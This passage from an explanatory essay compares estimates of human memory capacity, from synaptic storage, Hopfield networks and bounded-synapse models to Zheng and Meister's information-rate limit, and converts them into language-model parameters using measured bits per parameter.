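Both errors have been repeated since. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), the press release for Samavat and colleagues' paper, again claims ten times more storage, although the new estimate is slightly lower than the old one. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes. It cites Bartol and colleagues for "4.7 distinguishable states" per synapse, but their figure was 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits, and the paper's own range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would then give 28 to 280 terabytes.

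### From raw to usable capacity

Raw capacity is the information an observer could read by inspecting every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to write and read its memories through the activity of neurons. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction and adds the information stored in the choice of which neurons to connect, which the 59-terabyte estimate leaves out. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 neurons, its location could hold up to 10 bits, twice as much as its strength. Raw capacity could therefore be higher than that estimate.

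Neither figure measures how much a brain has learned. Karbowski and Urban found that the distributions of spine length and head width in the human hippocampus look similar at ages 2 and 71. The entropy of these sizes is therefore about the same in a toddler as in a 71-year-old, who has learned far more.

The Hopfield network, a classic model of how connections store memories, shows how far usable capacity can fall below raw capacity. It has *N* neurons, all connected to each other, and each neuron's state is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network adds the product of each pair of neurons' states to the strength of the connection between them, so that neurons in the same state push each other towards matching states. To recall the pattern, the network starts from a damaged version, and each neuron repeatedly updates its state to +1 if its total input is positive or −1 if it is negative.

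The patterns share the same connections, so they interfere with each other. During recall, the pattern being recalled contributes an input of about *N* to each neuron, while the *P* other patterns add random noise of about √(*NP*). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √(*N*/*P*), which shrinks as patterns accumulate. Above about 0.14*N* patterns, errors in some neurons push others into the wrong state, and recall fails. The network can thus recall about 0.14*N* patterns of *N* bits each from *N*² connections, or about 0.14 bits per connection.

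The raw capacity of such a network is much larger. With 1,000 neurons and 140 patterns, the strength of each connection is the sum of 140 terms that are each +1 or −1, and the entropy of that sum is about 4.6 bits. This happens to be almost the same as the estimate for CA1 synapses, but only 3 percent of the network's raw capacity is usable.

With other ways of setting the connections, a network can store more, up to about *N* patterns, or one bit per connection. It can also recognise many more patterns than it can recall. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a network with *N*² synapses can either recall about *N* items of *N* bits each or recognise about *N*² items at roughly one bit each. By that rule, about 10,000 synapses would be enough to recognise 10,000 random patterns, the number of pictures Standing showed. Photographs resemble each other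 more than random patterns do, so recognising them would probably take more synapses, but still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁴.

### Information held jointly by groups of synapses

Dividing a network's capacity by its number of connections doesn't show how much information exists only in combinations of connections. In *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, Fan and Mysore (2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) calculated how much information groups of connections jointly hold about a stored pattern. In their simulations of networks with a Hopfield-like learning rule, this information grew roughly as *n*^1.1, where *n* is the number of connections in the group, so a group held slightly more than the sum of what its members held separately.

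This exponent cannot safely be extrapolated to the whole brain. The largest groups had 20 connections. The confidence intervals for the exponent include 1, which would mean no gain, although a separate analysis found that the information per connection rises with group size. Fan and Mysore also cite studies of neural activity in which such gains appear mainly in groups of fewer than 200 neurons and larger groups become redundant. Joint information cannot raise the raw total, because the entropy of a group of synapses never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. A network also cannot retrieve more information about its patterns than its connections hold, so Fan and Mysore treat their result as an upper bound on usable capacity.

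*Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity* (2025) models a neuron that receives a few synapses from each axon, each responding at a different threshold. This neuron can learn more patterns than one with a single synapse per axon. If the synapses in pairs like those in CA1 also have different thresholds, they are more than duplicates, even when they are the same size.

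### Why new memories overwrite old ones

Connections in a Hopfield network can grow stronger without limit as patterns accumulate, but real synapses cannot. Stefano Fusi and Larry Abbott studied the consequences in *Limits on the memory storage capacity of bounded synapses* (2007). A synapse already at its maximum cannot record another increase, and a later decrease erases part of what it held, so continued learning overwrites old memories.

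A simple model with two possible strengths shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a neuron has *K* synapses, and each new memory sets any given synapse to the strength it requires with probability *q*. A fraction *q* of the synapses then carries the memory. Each later memory overwrites the same fraction of what is left, so after *t* more memories the ratio of signal to noise is about

√*K* × *q* × e^(−*qt*).

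This falls to 1 when *t* = ln(*q*√*K*)/*q*. With 10,000 synapses and *q* = 0.1, a memory lasts only until 23 more have been stored. Slower learning (a smaller *q*) preserves old memories for longer but makes each new one fainter. Memories last longest at *q* = 0.027, when 37 more can be stored before the signal falls to 1. If synaptic strengths could grow without limit, the signal would stay above 1 until the neuron had stored about 10,000 memories.

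Synapses with more than two possible strengths can retain memories longer, but only under certain conditions. Fusi and Abbott found that memory lifetimes grow with the square of the number of strengths if strengthening and weakening are exactly balanced. Going from 2 strengths to 26 would then make memories last about 170 times longer. Without that balance, the same increase can still make memories last about 13 times longer, in proportion to the number of strengths, if synapses change by smaller steps as they approach their limits.

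Later models relax the limit further. In Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi's *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation* (2016), each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds. The fast variables store new memories and gradually pass them to slower ones, where new learning disrupts them less. Memory lifetimes in this model grow almost in proportion to the number of synapses. However, *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning* (2025) reports that calculations that use average firing rates and ignore the randomness of individual signals substantially overestimate how many memories survive. It counts a memory as lost once more than half of the neurons recalled in response to a cue are the wrong ones.

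For 10¹⁴ synapses, these limits give the following totals. The last row assumes the best case of the two-strength model, in which a neuron with 10,000 synapses retains about 37 one-bit memories.

| Assumption | Bits per synapse | Total bits | Multiple of a billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity at 26 sizes | 4.7 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 470,000 |
| Best case for a Hopfield network, or recognition only | about 1 | 10¹⁴ | 100,000 |
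| Hopfield network with the classic learning rule | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 14,000 |
| Two-strength synapses with constant overwriting | 0.004 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 400 |

If 10¹⁴ synapses held only a billion bits, each would store an average of a hundred-thousandth of a bit. The two-strength model gives 400 times that amount, and even this is probably too low, because the model has neither intermediate strengths nor any protection for old memories. Interference and overwriting could therefore explain much of the gap between the two kinds of estimate, but not all of it.

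## Why the estimates differ, and what follows for machines

A brain cannot store more information than it receives. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this limit to make the fullest direct comparison of the two kinds of estimate. The two neuroscientists, at the California Institute of Technology, put the brain's capacity at about 50 terabytes and the most it could ever need to store at under 5 gigabytes. Their argument, which later appeared in the journal *Neuron*, has four premises:

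1. Synapses store memories. A brain has about 10¹⁴ of them at about 5 bits each, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. (This is 62.5 terabytes, which Zheng and Meister round to 50.)
2. The information in a brain's wiring comes from the genome or the senses.
3. The genome supplies at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. This allows two bits for each of its 3 billion bases and generously supposes that every base affects the brain independently.
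4. People take in about 10 bits per second at best. Someone who did so for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, just under 4 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 4 gigabytes is about 30 times Landauer's because they assume a rate five times his, a longer life, no sleep and no forgetting. Even so, the synapse-based estimate of capacity is about 10,000 times the amount that would need storing.

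According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng did not believe the figure of 10 bits per second at first and checked it against a century of studies. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the rate is 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or 5 bits per second.

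Zheng and Meister list some higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A century at 50 bits per second would still produce only 20 gigabytes. They also discuss a report that someone memorised a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, which would require nearly 100 bits per second. They doubt the report because no others have supported it, and even that rate would produce only about 40 gigabytes in a century.

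The exact rate therefore matters much less than whether everything people learn passes through this narrow channel. Storing 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in a century would take about 160,000 bits per second, and the senses supply far more. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million for the human retina. At those rates, a brain could fill all its synapses in a century by permanently storing one of every 60 to 600 bits from a single eye.

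### Does all learning pass through the 10-bit channel?

The estimate of 10 bits per second includes only differences that matter to the task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn a few times a second. The finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch needed to make each turn do not count. People had to learn these movements too, so the rate at which they make choices need not limit the rate at which they learn. Jiang regards the size of any faster internal stream of plans or meanings as an open empirical question.

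Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made a related objection in The New York Times (2024). Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and he said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory also described the limit in Scientific American as one on "conscious thoughts". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a comment on Zheng and Meister's paper in 2025.

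Sauerbrei's objection weakens the claim about behaviour more than the claim about memory. The signals that keep a person upright are useful for a fraction of a second, and storing most of them would serve no purpose. Learning to walk does leave lasting changes, but those changes could contain far less information than the signals that produced them.

Zheng and Meister's own reply to the objection about unconscious learning uses a well-known experiment on kittens. Experimenters raised the kittens among vertical black and white stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw stripes up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten that adapted perfectly to this learned only

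log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

They make the same argument about other statistics of natural scenes, such as the range of colours. Each takes a few bits to describe and is much the same across the visual field, so the brain does not have to learn it separately for every point.

The calculation measures how much the range narrowed but not where it lies. Choosing its centre from 180 possibilities, one degree apart, would take another 7.5 bits. That is still tiny, so the conclusion holds for the stripes. It does not extend to everything people learn through exposure. A few bits cannot describe a particular face or voice, and people learn to recognise many of them without trying to memorise them. The students in Kuhbandner and colleagues' experiment even retained some faint detail of pictures they were ignoring, which shows that attention is not strictly necessary for storage. Premise 4 is therefore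 well supported for what people deliberately study and uncertain for the rest.

### How much of the gap each explanation could cover

The raw synaptic capacity of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, a gap of 5.7 orders of magnitude. In principle, unfilled capacity could explain the whole gap.

But synapses vary in size even before they store a memory, and their range of sizes is similar in a toddler and a 71-year-old. If Zheng and Meister's limits are right, genes and experience together supply less than 0.01 percent of the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Then either chance determines nearly all the rest, or many synapses vary together and so jointly hold much less than the raw total. The matching pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus are evidence against pure chance, but the activity that set their sizes could have been the brain's own random firing rather than anything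 worth remembering.

**Redundant storage.** A brain may use many synapses to store one fact. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin examine how memory could work if single neurons, or small groups of them, each responded to only one person, object or event. Researchers had recently found human neurons that seemed to do this. In one of the paper's models, each memory has its own neuron. A memory describes a person by 50 properties, each with 20 possible values, so it contains 50 × log₂ 20 ≈ 216 bits. The neuron needs 1,000 input and 1,000 output connections to store it, or about 0.11 bits per connection. Each connection has two possible strengths and could hold one bit, so the model uses about a tenth of its raw capacity. If ten neurons stored copies of the same memory, the model would use about a hundredth.

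Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain contains many duplicate neurons. Only one neuron of each type serves each point in the primate retina, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person to part of the scene. This is good evidence against spare neurons in the visual system, but a memory can still be redundant if it is spread over many synapses. The kittens may be an example, since learning a few bits about stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. This kind of redundancy could explain one or two factors of ten in the gap between the estimates. The two-strength model with constant overwriting explains about three, but that already includes some of this redundancy, because every memory in the model occupies many synapses.

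Landauer speculated that spare capacity lets people find memories quickly and from many different cues. The model with one neuron per memory shows how this could work. A quarter of a remembered person's properties is enough to make the right neuron fire, and that neuron then reactivates the full description. New memories go to unused neurons, so they barely disturb old ones.

A cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses at 4.7 bits each has a raw capacity of about 33,000 bits. If it stored only one picture, which takes 14 bits by Landauer's estimate, it would use more than 2,000 times the capacity the picture requires, or 3.4 factors of ten. A billion bits of such pictures would occupy about 70 million neurons, less than half a percent of those in the cortex. Collins and Jin estimate that the highly selective neurons in the human recordings could represent 100,000 or more categories. That is compatible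 with such a system but doesn't show that the brain stores most memories this way. This explanation overlaps with redundancy, because both use many synapses to store a few bits, so their factors of ten cannot simply be added.

**Skills and perceptual knowledge.** Memory tests rarely measure motor skills or perceptual knowledge. At Landauer's rate, ten thousand hours of practice would add only 7 percent to his total. Perceptual learning may add more. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. Each category label carries up to 10 bits, so the labels gave the network at most about 10 million bits. Learning a hundred tasks of that size would at most double Landauer's estimate of a billion bits.

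This comparison suggests that skills and perception account for less than a factor of ten of the difference between the estimates, but it leaves out any memory of the images themselves. If people permanently stored even a thousandth of the 10 million bits per second from the retina, they would accumulate 1.5 × 10¹³ bits over 70 years of waking life, more than 10,000 times Landauer's estimate. The kitten studies and people's faint memories of ignored pictures provide no evidence of storage on that scale.

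Suppose overwriting and redundant storage together explain a factor of 1,000 in the gap between the estimates, and skills and perception explain a factor of 10. Unfilled capacity could easily explain the remaining factor of about 50.

**Storage outside synapses.** In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) discusses the comparison of 50 terabytes with 4 gigabytes but questions whether synapses hold lasting memories at all. His evidence includes the findings that most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, and that fruit fly larvae trained to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis breaks up the relevant synapses. The turnover of spines is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hippocampus may hold many memories only until the cortex has stored them. Cook suggests that the machinery for reading genes in the cell nucleus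 stores memories instead, a proposal he describes as speculation. If he is right, the number of synapses does not measure memory capacity, and the gap between the two estimates needs no explanation.

### Bits and parameters in machines

In 1988, Merkle suggested that a device with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", if people knew how to organise it, because Landauer's estimate seemed to put a person's memory at only a few hundred megabytes. Matching each synapse to one parameter, an adjustable number in an artificial neural network, suggests a much larger machine. A network the size of the brain would have about 100 trillion parameters.

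In a language model, unlike a brain, researchers can measure both the size of the store and how much training puts into it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define what a model θ has memorised about a dataset *X* as

mem(*X*, θ) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|θ),

where H(*X*) is the information in the dataset and H(*X*|θ) is the information still needed to reconstruct it with the model's help. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

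As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter was a 16-bit number, so less than a quarter of the raw storage was usable. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the raw storage but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The number of distinguishable strengths is thus a poor guide to usable capacity in these networks, and may be in the brain too.

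The rate also depends on what a model learns and how researchers measure it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. The table converts both kinds of brain estimate into parameters at each rate.

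| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10⁹ bits | Parameters for 5 × 10¹⁴ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 280 million | 140 trillion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, artificial facts | 2 | 500 million | 250 trillion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 1.3 billion | 640 trillion |

The figures in the last column are probably much too high, because they are the brain's raw capacity divided by the usable capacity of a parameter. At the Hopfield network's 0.14 bits per synapse, the brain's usable capacity would be 1.4 × 10¹³ bits, which would fit into about 4 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each. With two-strength synapses and constant overwriting, about 110 billion parameters would be enough. The choice of memory model therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than a thousand.

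The figures for a billion bits are low for a different reason, which is that Landauer counted what people learn but not what they are born with. Zheng and Meister's limit of 5 gigabytes includes the genome and would take about 11 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each. Even that many parameters would provide only the storage. GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, has about 1.5 billion parameters and could therefore memorise more than 5 billion bits, over five times Landauer's total for a person, yet it is nowhere near human ability. The hard part of Merkle's conclusion was therefore his condition about organising the hardware.

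Two models could hold the same number of bits and differ greatly in what they can do, because a model's ability depends on which patterns it has found. Memorisation tests on random data deliberately exclude patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, the models memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen.

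Learning may also require more storage than the knowledge it produces. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, while a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language. If the brain's spare synapses help people learn from so little, a machine that can store only the final billion bits might need far more data, or a better way of learning, to acquire them.

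Neither total determines how much computation a machine would need. Some language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models used just 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time, yet their capacity was lower than that of ordinary models of the same total size by a factor of only 1.3. The amount of computation can therefore change by a factor of about ten while storage hardly changes. Estimating the brain's computation would also require knowing the rate at which synapses pass signals. At a few signals per second, 10¹⁴ synapses would handle several hundred trillion a second, but the number of computer operations needed to replace each signal depends on how much of that activity is redundant and how much processing takes place within each neuron.
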